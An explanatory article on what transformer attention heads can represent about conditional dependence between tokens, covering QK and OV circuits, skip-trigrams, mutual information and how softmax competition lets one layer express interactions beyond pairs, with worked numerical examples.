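# What transformer attention can represent about conditional dependence between tokens

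## How attention works and what it means for tokens to depend on one another

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and computes probabilities for a missing or upcoming token. Attention is the part that carries information from one token's position to another's. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Earlier systems had mostly combined attention with recurrent networks, which process a sentence one step at a time, but the transformer uses attention without recurrence.

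An attention head, the basic unit of attention, scores tokens two at a time, but many relations in language involve more than two. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook chapter on language processing, gives the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" means the road. The link between "it" and "chicken" therefore depends on a third word. Whether a mechanism built on pairwise scores can represent such a link depends on exactly what it computes and on what "dependence" means, since the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

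### What the model predicts

The most common kind of language model works from left to right, using the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to assign a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of $-\log p$ for the tokens that actually came next. The context window is the set of tokens the model can use when it makes a prediction, and its size ranges from thousands of tokens to millions.

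A masked language model fills gaps instead. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how BERT, the best-known such model, is trained. Training picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model then guesses the original of each picked token from the words on both sides. Some of the picked tokens are not blanked because users will give the finished model ordinary text, which has no blanks.

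Left-to-right and masked models estimate different probabilities. At the word "it" in the chicken sentence, a left-to-right model has no access to "tired" or "wide", so its computation at that position is the same whichever word comes later. A masked model estimates the probability of one token given all the others in the sentence, both before and after it, which is the probability used in one of the definitions of dependence below.

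### One attention head, step by step

Every token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding, of some fixed length $d$ (512 in the original transformer). Each layer then adds its output to that list. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate, since the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the stream into one number per vocabulary token, the logit. The softmax function converts logits $u$ to probabilities that sum to one:

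$$\text{softmax}(u)_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_m e^{u_m}}$$

A transformer with no layers still works as a language model, though a poor one. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the best it can do, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is approximate how often each token follows each other token. It can learn that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it needs attention to make predictions that depend on earlier tokens.

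A head has four matrices, all of them learned in training. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row of numbers. For each position the head computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V$$

The query stands for a token in its role as the current one, and the key for a token in its role as a candidate to draw information from. The attention score of the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights. The fourth matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

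$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write the part before $W^O$ as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The restriction to $j \le i$ keeps a left-to-right model from using tokens it is supposed to predict. Implementations set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Masked language models omit this step. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the division, scores with magnitude 8 or more would be common at $d_k = 64$. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and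 the gradients that drive learning would almost vanish.

We can compute one head's output at "the" in the three-token sequence "referee blew the", using made-up numbers. Let the query of "the" be (1, 1, 1, 1), so $d_k = 4$ and the divisor is 2.

| | referee | blew | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −1, 0) |
| Query · key | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential of score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
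| Weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Value | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing by that sum gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is (0.665 × 3 + 0.245 × 1, 0.245 × 1), or about (2.24, 0.24). Suppose that $W^O$ and the unembedding together add the first number to the logit of "whistle" and the second to the logit of "candle". If the two words had equal logits before and were the only candidates, the head raises the probability of "whistle" from 50% to 88%.

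In practice, each layer runs many heads in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of length 64, and BERT has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Vaswani and colleagues describe a layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding each result separately to the residual stream, which lets researchers study a head on its own.

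### The two circuits inside a head

Elhage and colleagues also observe that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \,(W^Q W^{K\top})\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{contribution of } j \text{ to } i \;=\; \alpha_{ij}\; x_j \,(W^V W^O)$$

The product $W^Q W^{K\top}$ is the core of the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines how much one token attends to another. The product $W^V W^O$ is the core of the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what an attended token contributes. In the first layer, leaving position aside, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are plain token embeddings, so each circuit can be multiplied out into a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary token. The QK table holds a score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The OV table holds the amount by which each earlier token would raise or lower the logit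 of each possible next token if it received full attention weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

In the worked example, the QK entry for "the" and "referee" is 2 (after scaling), and the OV entry for "referee" and "whistle" is 3. Together they make up what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, in which an earlier "referee" and a current "the" change the probability that "whistle" comes next. The OV table has no column for the current token, so if "the" and "his" both put a weight of 0.665 on "referee", "referee" adds the same amount to "whistle" after either of them.

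If the attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of its inputs, a sum with one term per token. The complication is in how the weights are computed. The score for a pair of positions depends only on their two residual vectors, but the weight also depends on every other score in the row, through the sum in the softmax denominator. From the second layer on, each residual vector already contains information from other tokens, so the score between two positions may depend on more than the two tokens at those positions.

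### Position and the feed-forward layers

Nothing in the formulas so far mentions word order apart from the restriction to earlier tokens. A masked model built from them alone would get the same set of vectors from "dog bites man" as from "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues repaired this by adding to each embedding a vector that depends only on the position, made of sines and cosines of different frequencies:

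$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\big(pos/10000^{2i/d}\big), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\big(pos/10000^{2i/d}\big)$$

The wavelengths run from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$ positions. Moving a fixed number of positions applies the same rotation to the vector anywhere in the text, so a head's QK matrix can pick out "the token just before this one" by applying that rotation. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results.

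Rotary encoding, which many newer models use, applies the rotation inside the attention head and adds nothing to the embeddings. It rotates the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ by angles proportional to $i$ and $j$ before the head takes their dot product. Rotating both by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the offset $i - j$.

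After the heads of a layer have added their outputs, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In the original transformer, the feed-forward layer widens the 512 numbers at each position to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and narrows the result to 512 again. It has no access to other positions because, as Jurafsky and Martin stress, attention is the only component of a transformer layer that takes in information from other tokens. It can, however, combine information that attention heads have already brought to one position. If $a$ and $b$ are each 1 when a certain token is present in the context and 0 when it is absent, then $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ is 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, which no sum of one term for $a$ and one for $b$ can achieve.

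### Co-occurrence and mutual information

The loosest sense in which two tokens can depend on each other is that they turn up together. Co-occurrence is a count: how often two tokens appear in the same sentence, article or window of text, whatever the other tokens are. Raw counts favour common words, so the usual measure compares the count with what chance would produce. This is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

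$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words occur together exactly as often as they would if they were independent, and each additional unit doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* uses a small table of Wikipedia counts with 11,716 co-occurrences in total. "Information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times, but both are so frequent in the table that their PMI is only 0.09. "Cherry" and "pie" occur together 442 times and have a PMI of 4.38, about 21 times the chance rate. "Cherry" and "computer" have a PMI of −6.7.

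PMI is biased toward rare words. For example, the highest value in the table, 5.51 for "strawberry" and "sugar", is based on 19 co-occurrences. Negative values are even less reliable. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, showing that they occur together less often than chance requires showing that their joint probability is well below one in a trillion, and few collections of text are large enough for that. Practitioners therefore often replace negative values with zero.

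Averaging PMI over all combinations of outcomes, each weighted by its probability, gives the mutual information of two variables:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

### A dependence that disappears: "goal" and "referee"

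Both measures ignore the rest of the text, which can make them misleading. Imagine 1,000 news articles, 100 of them about football. Among the football articles, 60 contain "goal", 40 contain "referee", and 24 contain both. Among the other 900, 90 contain "goal" (mostly in the sense of an aim), 10 contain "referee", and 1 contains both.

Across the whole collection, "goal" and "referee" look closely linked. "Goal" appears in 150 of the 1,000 articles (15%), but in 25 of the 50 that contain "referee" (50%). The PMI is $\log_2(0.025 / (0.15 \times 0.05)) = 1.74$. Among football articles, "goal" appears in 60% overall and in 24 of the 40 that contain "referee", which is also 60%. Outside football, "goal" appears in 10% of articles, with or without "referee". Once the topic is known, the presence of "referee" doesn't change the probability that "goal" appears.

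The term for this is conditional independence. $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, for all values,

$$p(x,y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)$$

or, put another way, if $p(x \mid y, z) = p(x \mid z)$. Where the equation fails for some values, the two are conditionally dependent given $Z$. The amount of dependence that remains is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}$$

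For the two words it is 0.026 bits without the topic (small because most articles contain neither word) and exactly zero with it.

A language model has to infer the topic from other tokens, such as "league" or "kick-off", because no label tells it that the text is about football. If those tokens make football 50% likely, "referee" still raises the probability of "goal" from 35% to 59%. If they make football 99% likely, "referee" raises that probability only from 59.5% to 60.0%. Whether two tokens depend on each other given the rest of the text is therefore partly determined by how much text there is.

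### A dependence that appears: two coins

Conditioning can also work in the other direction. Toss two fair coins, and let a third variable record whether they match. There are four possible outcomes, each with probability 1/4:

| First coin | Second coin | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | yes |
| heads | tails | no |
| tails | heads | no |
| tails | tails | yes |

Any two of the three columns look like independent tosses of a fair coin. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the other coin or whether the two match, so every pairwise PMI is zero. But any two of the variables determine the third. The mutual information between the two coins is 0 bits, and it rises to 1 bit, the maximum for a fair coin, once we condition on whether they match. A table of pairwise co-occurrences, however large, would not show that these variables are related.

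Language has roughly similar cases. Suppose half of a set of film reviews say "good" and half say "bad", half of each group put "not" before the adjective, and "not" always reverses the meaning. Then neither the adjective nor the presence of "not" predicts by itself whether the reviewer liked the film, but the two together determine it. Real reviews are less symmetrical, so each word carries some information alone, but some information still comes only from the combination.

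### Interaction order

The coins call for a way to state how many variables a relation needs. Take any function $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of several tokens, for instance a logit or the logarithm of a joint probability, and try to write it as a sum of terms that each depend on a subset $S$ of the tokens:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{S} g_S(x_S)$$

The interaction order of $f$ is the smallest $k$ for which such a sum exists with no term depending on more than $k$ tokens. For the topic example, with $g$ for "goal", $r$ for "referee" and $t$ for the topic,

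$$\log p(g,r,t) = \log p(t) + \log p(g \mid t) + \log p(r \mid t)$$

No term contains more than two variables, so the order is two. For the coins, the order is three. To keep the logarithms finite, suppose the third variable is correct only 90% of the time about whether the coins match, and write $+1$ for heads and for "match" and $-1$ for tails and for "no match". Then $\log p = c + (\log 3)\, s_1 s_2 s_3$, where $c$ is a constant. The only other term is the product of all three variables.

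With two tokens that can each take one of two values, a single number settles whether they interact. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two choices for one token and $b$ and $b'$ two choices for the other:

$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(a',b) - f(a,b') + f(a',b')$$

If each token adds a fixed amount to $f$, the four terms cancel and $\Delta$ is zero. If $\Delta$ is not zero, the effect of swapping $a$ for $a'$ differs between $b$ and $b'$.

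Two conventions can change the answer. The first is which tokens count as part of an interaction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, define pairwise effects on token $i$ as a sum $\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, w_{x_j}$, where $f$ measures how strongly token $j$ affects token $i$ and $w$ determines the form of that influence. For them, a three-way interaction involves a third input token. Elhage and colleagues also count the predicted token, so the same kind of pairwise effect becomes a relation among three tokens, such as "referee", "the" and "whistle".

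The other convention is the scale, and a claim that tokens interact in a model's predictions means little unless the scale is known. Suppose two candidates for the next word start out equally likely, and each of two context tokens adds 2 to the logit of the first candidate. The tokens do not interact on the logit scale, because their effects add. In probabilities, the first token raises the candidate from 50% to 88%, but the second raises it only from 88% to 98%, because probabilities cannot exceed one.

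### Three questions about conditional dependence

These definitions divide the question "does a transformer capture conditional dependence between tokens?" into three, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different questions.

(a) Does the model predict $p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context})$ well? Training optimizes this directly, and the average of $-\log p$ on held-out text measures it. In this sense every language model represents conditional probabilities, and a good one captures much of the conditional dependence between tokens, whatever its attention heads compute. But a good score does not show how the model makes its predictions. In the news articles, if a model works out the topic from other words, storing a separate link between "goal" and "referee" doesn't improve its predictions. A model that does store this link can use it as a substitute for the topic,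 without ever representing the topic itself.

(b) Do two tokens stay informative about each other given the rest? In symbols, is $I(X_i; X_j \mid X_{\text{rest}})$ above zero? "Goal" and "referee" are no longer informative about each other once the other words have settled the topic. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "are" and "keys" stay informative about each other, because "are" agrees with the plural "keys" and knowing the nearer noun "cabinet" does not make "keys" any less relevant. Statistical models that describe text or other sequences through pairs alone give each direct link its own parameter, called a coupling. We can ask about conditional dependence in the language itself or in a model of it. For a masked model, a simple test in principle is to change token $j$, keep everything else the same, and see whether the probabilities at position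 $i$ change. If they do not change for any choice of token $j$, the model treats the two as independent given that surrounding text.

(c) Does one token's effect on the prediction change with a third token? This is called interaction, and $\Delta$ measures it. In the noisy version of the coins, switching the first coin from tails to heads raises the log-odds of a match by 4.4 if the second coin shows heads and lowers them by 4.4 if it shows tails, so the effect averaged over the second coin is zero.

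If the answer to (c) is yes, so is the answer to (b). When the effect of one token varies with another, that effect cannot be zero for every value of the other token, so the first token and the predicted one are dependent given the rest. The converse is false, because two tokens that each add a fixed amount to a logit both matter given the other but do not interact on that scale. To predict well, a model needs to represent interactions only where the text has them. In the example with exact coins, a model that reads both tosses but can only add their separate effects has a loss of 1 bit when predicting the match, which is no better than guessing, while a model that can combine the tosses reaches zero loss.

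The example of the head applied to "referee blew the" partly illustrates (c). "Referee" contributed 0.665 × 3, or about 2.0, to the logit of "whistle". Suppose "swung" replaces "blew" and its key yields a score of 3 instead of 1. The weight on "referee" then falls to 0.26 and its contribution to 0.78, although the score between "the" and "referee" is still 2 and the OV entry is still 3. The verb changes the noun's effect only through the denominator of the softmax.

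## What a single attention head can express

Replacing "blew" with "swung" lowered the weight on "referee", although the score between "referee" and "the" stayed the same. This happens because softmax makes tokens compete for weight, so it helps to analyze the scores without that competition first and add it later. The simplest setting is a one-layer attention-only transformer, which has embeddings, one layer of heads and an unembedding, but no feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues studied small attention-only models partly because they had made much less progress in understanding feed-forward layers.

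### From token pairs to skip-trigrams

A transformer with no layers can store only a table $B(b,c)$ of token-pair statistics, where $b$ is the current token and $c$ the next. Adding a layer of heads leaves this table in place, because the current token's embedding still travels along the residual stream to the unembedding, and the heads only add to it. Multiplying out the matrices gives the logit of $c$ at position $i$:

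$$\text{logit}(c) = B(b,c) + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\; OV_h(a_j, c)$$

Here $a_j$ is the token at position $j$, $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on it, and $OV_h(a_j,c)$ is the entry for $a_j$ and $c$ in that head's OV table. When the model has heads, $B$ no longer has to match the pair statistics exactly, because the heads account for part of them. Elhage and colleagues found that $B$ often covers pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict.

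Each term in the double sum is a skip-trigram of $a_j$, $b$ and $c$, where $b$ affects the weight. This is why Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as a combination of a token-pair model and several skip-trigram models, one for each head. Some of the skip-trigrams they found look odd until one knows how the tokenizer splits words. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset.

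Most of the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined mainly copy. When such a head attends to a token, it raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. They measured copying with the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits, and a random table would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

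The QK table limits copying by giving high scores only where the earlier token would be a plausible continuation of the current one. It also helps some heads complete words that the tokenizer has split. In the models studied, the tokenizer has a single token for "Ralph" with a space before it, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for instance after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and then raise the logit of "alph".

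### Why "keep … in bay" becomes more likely too

Although a skip-trigram involves three tokens, a head doesn't have a separate number for every triple. Elhage and colleagues compare what it stores to a function of the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where $f_1$ stands for the attention from the current token $b$ to the earlier token $a$, and $f_2$ for the OV entry. No factor contains both $b$ and $c$. The current token affects how strongly the head reads the earlier one, but it has no influence on which next tokens benefit.

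Their example uses the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", in which other words often separate "keep" from the rest of the phrase. Suppose a head puts an attention weight of 0.6 on "keep" when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at", and that its OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and from "keep" to "bay" are both 4.

| Text so far | Added to the logit of "mind" | Added to the logit of "bay" |
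|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| keep … at | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The head raises the logit of the last word in both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it raises the logit by exactly the same amount in "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". An increase of 2.4 in its logit makes "bay" 11 times as likely relative to any word whose logit the head doesn't change.

Adjusting the numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio between the "mind" and "bay" columns is the same in every row whatever the entries are. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider the two possible ways to favour "keep … in mind". Raising the score between "in" and "keep" also raises "bay" after "in". Shifting the OV entries of "keep" toward "mind", say to 6 and 2, makes the head add 3 to "mind" and only 1 to "bay" after "at", which ranks "keep … at mind" above "keep … at bay".

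The effects of one earlier token can be written as a matrix with a row for each current token and a column for each next token. For a single head, this matrix has rank one. The ideal matrix for "keep" has large entries for "in mind" and "at bay" and zeros elsewhere, so it has rank two, and two heads are enough to produce it. One can attend to "keep" only from "in" and make "mind" more likely, while the other attends to it only from "at" and makes "bay" more likely. But a model has far fewer heads than there are phrases, so each head has to handle many skip-trigrams at once.

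The token-pair table partly offsets the unwanted boosts. If "bay" is 10,000 times less likely after "in" than a common word the head doesn't affect, boosting it by a factor of 11 still leaves it about 900 times less likely. Elhage and colleagues therefore think a head that boosts all four combinations probably helps the model overall, though they call the unwanted boosts bugs. They often saw these bugs in their one-layer models but did not determine how much the bugs increase prediction loss or how far they persist in larger models. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest a variant of attention that scores three tokens together, which would let "deadline" raise the probability of "mind" after "keep the deadline in".

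### What attention represents exactly without softmax

Ustaomeroglu and Qu prove a precise version of the claim that attention handles pairs. They study linear attention, which omits softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Their theorem covers sums of pairwise effects, with $f$ for the strength of each effect and the vector $w$ for its form:

$$y_i = \sum_j f(a_i, a_j)\, w_{a_j}$$

According to the theorem, a single layer of linear attention can represent every such function exactly, at all positions and for texts of any length, if the embedding dimension $d$ equals the vocabulary size. No smaller dimension is enough for all these functions.

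The first half of the proof is by construction. If there are as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens, the token embeddings can all be at right angles to each other. The matrix that produces the scores then has a free entry for each pair of tokens, which we set to that pair's value of $f$, and the value matrix can map each token to whatever $w$ requires. The second half uses the fact that the table of scores between all vocabulary tokens has rank at most $d$. If $f$ is 1 when two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, its table is the identity matrix, whose rank equals the size of the vocabulary, so no smaller $d$ can produce it.

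The theorem covers every pairwise interaction only when the output is a single number. The sum can then include any function $g(a_i,a_j)$ of two tokens, because $f$ can equal $g$ and $w$ can be 1 everywhere. If the output is a vector, such as a list of logits, the direction of a token's effect depends only on $w_{a_j}$, and the current token can only scale the effect or reverse its sign. For example, the theorem does not cover an effect of "keep" that favours "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", even though that effect depends on just two input tokens. The functions in the theorem have the same factored form and the same bug as skip-trigrams.

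Real models are also nowhere near the required dimension. With keys of length 64, the rank of a head's QK table is at most 64, while the vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens. For smaller embeddings, Ustaomeroglu and Qu bound the error. When the output has no more dimensions than the embedding, the error at each position is at most

$$L \cdot \max_a \lVert w_a \rVert \cdot \sigma_{d+1}(F)$$

where $L$ is the length of the text, $F$ is the table of values of $f$, and $\sigma_{d+1}(F)$ is its singular value number $d+1$, in descending order. A table with a few strong patterns has singular values that fall quickly, and a small embedding then approximates it well. The singular values of the identity table are all 1, so for that table the bound doesn't improve until $d$ reaches the size of the vocabulary.

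Softmax relaxes this requirement, because a head needs only the right ordering of scores and a wide enough gap between them. In principle, a head could attend to exact copies of the current token using only two dimensions. If the embeddings are evenly spaced points on a circle, each token's dot product with itself is slightly larger than with any other token, and multiplying all the scores by a big enough constant gives the exact copies nearly all of the weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the constant would have to be in the billions, but in a few dozen dimensions the embeddings can be much farther apart, so a much smaller constant is enough.

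Linear attention needs fewer parameters than a linear fully connected network because a head applies the same table to every pair of positions. For a vocabulary of size $V$, it needs on the order of $V^2$ parameters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also prove that a linear fully connected network, which has separate parameters for each position, needs at least on the order of $L^2V^2$ to represent the same functions over $L$ positions. With 20 positions, the extra factor of $L^2$ is 400.

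A test of the theory used simulated agents moving across a grid. Each agent's penalty is the number of other agents close enough to collide with it, which is a sum over pairs. Training used groups of 20 agents, with 360 possible values for the coordinate that matters. The trained layer had errors of about $10^{-7}$, both on new groups of 20 and on groups of 2 to 40. This supports the theorem where its assumptions hold, but the task has no triple interactions and the model has no softmax.

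### What softmax adds: competition between tokens

With softmax, two earlier tokens can affect each other's contributions even though no score involves both of them. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, credits Shlegeris with the argument that a one-layer attention-only transformer can represent more than skip-trigrams can. Shlegeris's example is a language with only four strings:

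ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. If the first letter is A, then C is followed by T and D by F. If the first letter is B, then C is followed by F and D by T. The third letter, which is the current token, is always Q, so it provides no information. Knowing only one of the first two letters leaves a 50% chance of T. This is the coin example with letters in place of heads and tails.

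No sum of skip-trigrams can solve it. In such a sum, each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the difference between the logits of T and F, even if the amount is allowed to depend on the letter's position. Write $g$ for this difference, as a function of the first two letters. The amounts cancel in the interaction measure $\Delta$:

$$g(A,C) - g(B,C) - g(A,D) + g(B,D) = 0$$

Correct predictions require $g$ to be positive for AC and BD and negative for BC and AD. All four terms would then be positive, so their sum could not be zero. If the four strings are equally common, a sum of skip-trigrams can do no better than assign 50% to each answer, a loss of 1 bit.

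A single layer with two heads solves the task. Let the first head's scores from Q be 8 for B, 4 for C and D, and 0 for A and Q. The score for C is the same in every string, but its weight is not:

$$\text{after A: } \frac{e^4}{e^0 + e^4 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{56.6} = 0.965, \qquad \text{after B: } \frac{e^4}{e^8 + e^4 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{3036.6} = 0.018$$

B takes nearly all the weight from C and D. This head's OV table adds 5 to T for C, 5 to F for D, and nothing for the other letters. The head then gives the right answer after A and almost no answer after B. The second head swaps the roles of A and B. Its scores are 8 for A, 4 for C and D, and 0 for B and Q, and its OV table adds 5 to F for C and 5 to T for D.

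| Text so far | First head adds | Second head adds | Lead of T over F | Probability of the right letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 4.82 to T | 0.09 to F | +4.73 | 99.1% |
| ADQ | 4.82 to F | 0.09 to T | −4.73 | 99.1% |
| BCQ | 0.09 to T | 4.82 to F | −4.73 | 99.1% |
| BDQ | 0.09 to F | 4.82 to T | +4.73 | 99.1% |

Larger scores and OV entries bring the probability arbitrarily close to 100%. A and B matter here only because they draw attention weight away from other letters, since they add nothing to any logit themselves. Each head stores the resulting dependence in a difference between two scores.

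### Why one head is not enough

One head and the token-pair table cannot get all four strings right. With one head, the formula for the logits becomes

$$\text{logit}(c) = B(b,c) + \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\, OV(a_j,c)}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Multiplying every logit by the denominator doesn't change which one is largest, because the denominator is positive and is the same for every $c$. It turns the formula into

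$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\,\big(B(b,c) + OV(a_j,c)\big)$$

This is a sum with one term for each token, and each term depends only on that token, the current token and the next one. So for ranking next tokens, a one-layer attention-only model with one head is equivalent to a sum of skip-trigrams. No such sum can rank T and F correctly in all four strings. A second head has a different denominator. Multiplying by both denominators preserves the ranking, but the result contains terms that depend on two earlier tokens at once, so it is no longer a sum of skip-trigrams.

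Even one head can produce probabilities that a sum of skip-trigrams cannot. Used alone, the first head in the example gives the right letter a probability of 99.2% after A and 48% after B. Its average loss is about 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for the best possible sum of skip-trigrams. The loss is lower because the head's output strongly favors the right letter after A and has almost no effect after B, a combination that an additive model cannot produce.

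Adhikari trained one-layer models on a related task. Each input contains two different names, then one of the two again, then a marker, and the model has to output the name that occurred only once. For example, "John Mary John" should produce "Mary". With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads reached 100% accuracy. In the two-head model, one head's output pointed mostly toward the sum of the two names and the other's mostly toward the right name minus the wrong one, so adding the outputs cancels the wrong name.

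This shows that ordinary training can find a two-head solution, but it is weaker evidence for competition than the four strings are. Adhikari treats the task as impossible for skip-grams, which is true only if they ignore position. A rule that uses position could add 1 to the logit of a name in the first or second place and subtract 1 from the logit of the name in the third. The right name would end up with 1, and the repeated name and all absent names with 0. Two heads with fixed attention patterns could carry out this rule, one copying and one subtracting.

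However, the trained model relied on more than fixed patterns, since its second head distributed its weight differently depending on which name reappeared. The query always came from the same marker, and no key in a first layer contains information from other tokens, so only the softmax denominator can have caused that difference. A version trained without position embeddings still reached about 70% accuracy.

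### How many tokens can compete

The effect of competition isn't limited to two earlier tokens. Suppose that a token's exponentiated score is 10 and that the whole denominator is 20, so its weight is 0.5. Suppose also that replacing any one of several other tokens adds 2 to the denominator. After $m$ replacements the weight is $10/(20+2m)$, and one replacement lowers it by 0.045. If the replacements acted independently, a second would lower it by the same amount, but it lowers it by 0.0076 less. That gap is the interaction between two replaced tokens, or $\Delta$ applied to the weight. The corresponding difference for three tokens is 0.0017 in size. For any number $k$ of replacements, the difference is

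$$(-1)^k\, \frac{10 \cdot k! \cdot 2^k}{20 \cdot 22 \cdots (20+2k)}$$

and this is never zero. Strictly speaking, then, the interaction order of a softmax head's output has no fixed limit. It grows with the number of tokens whose scores can vary. In this example the higher-order parts shrink quickly, because each replacement changes only a small part of the denominator. In the four-string example they are large because one letter can dominate the entire sum.

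Competition also determines how a head responds to repetition. Suppose the text begins with a start marker that contributes nothing to the output, and that only the marker and the copies of one word score high enough to matter. If the word's score is 10 above the marker's, a single copy receives 99.995% of the weight and further copies change almost nothing, so the head detects whether the word is present. If its score is 5 below the marker's, one copy receives 0.7% of the weight, two receive 1.3% and ten receive 6.3%, so the head roughly counts the copies. The OV entry is the same in both cases. Linear attention always counts, because nothing limits the total of its weights.

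One layer of softmax attention cannot compute everything, even with unlimited interaction order. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved limits on such layers that hold even if every number in the model has infinitely many digits. Earlier proofs of this kind relied on limited precision. One of the affected tasks is function composition, which resembles answering "Where does Anna's boss live?" from a list of bosses and a list of addresses. A one-layer model with too few parameters for the size of the problem cannot solve it, whatever the parameters' values.

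### Can one read a head from its tables?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that one can read skip-trigrams directly off the QK and OV tables, without running the model. They thought this makes a one-layer attention-only model understandable in the way a giant linear regression is, with too much to hold in one's head but no mystery about the algorithm. They also warned that a head may have a zero where one expects a large entry because another head already produces that effect, and that scores for different current tokens are hard to compare because adding the same amount to every score in a row changes none of the weights.

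Shlegeris objected that a parameter is understandable only if someone can tell what it does without knowing the other parameters or the data. The score of 4 for C fails this test, because its effect depends on the 8 for B and on whether B appears in the text. Shlegeris also described how this could matter in a real language model, using the example of a head that reads nouns in news articles and raises the logits of related nouns. The head might also attend strongly to Python keywords and add nothing to the logits when it does. It would then have little effect in a Python file, but anyone listing its skip-trigrams would expect it to keep suggesting nouns there.

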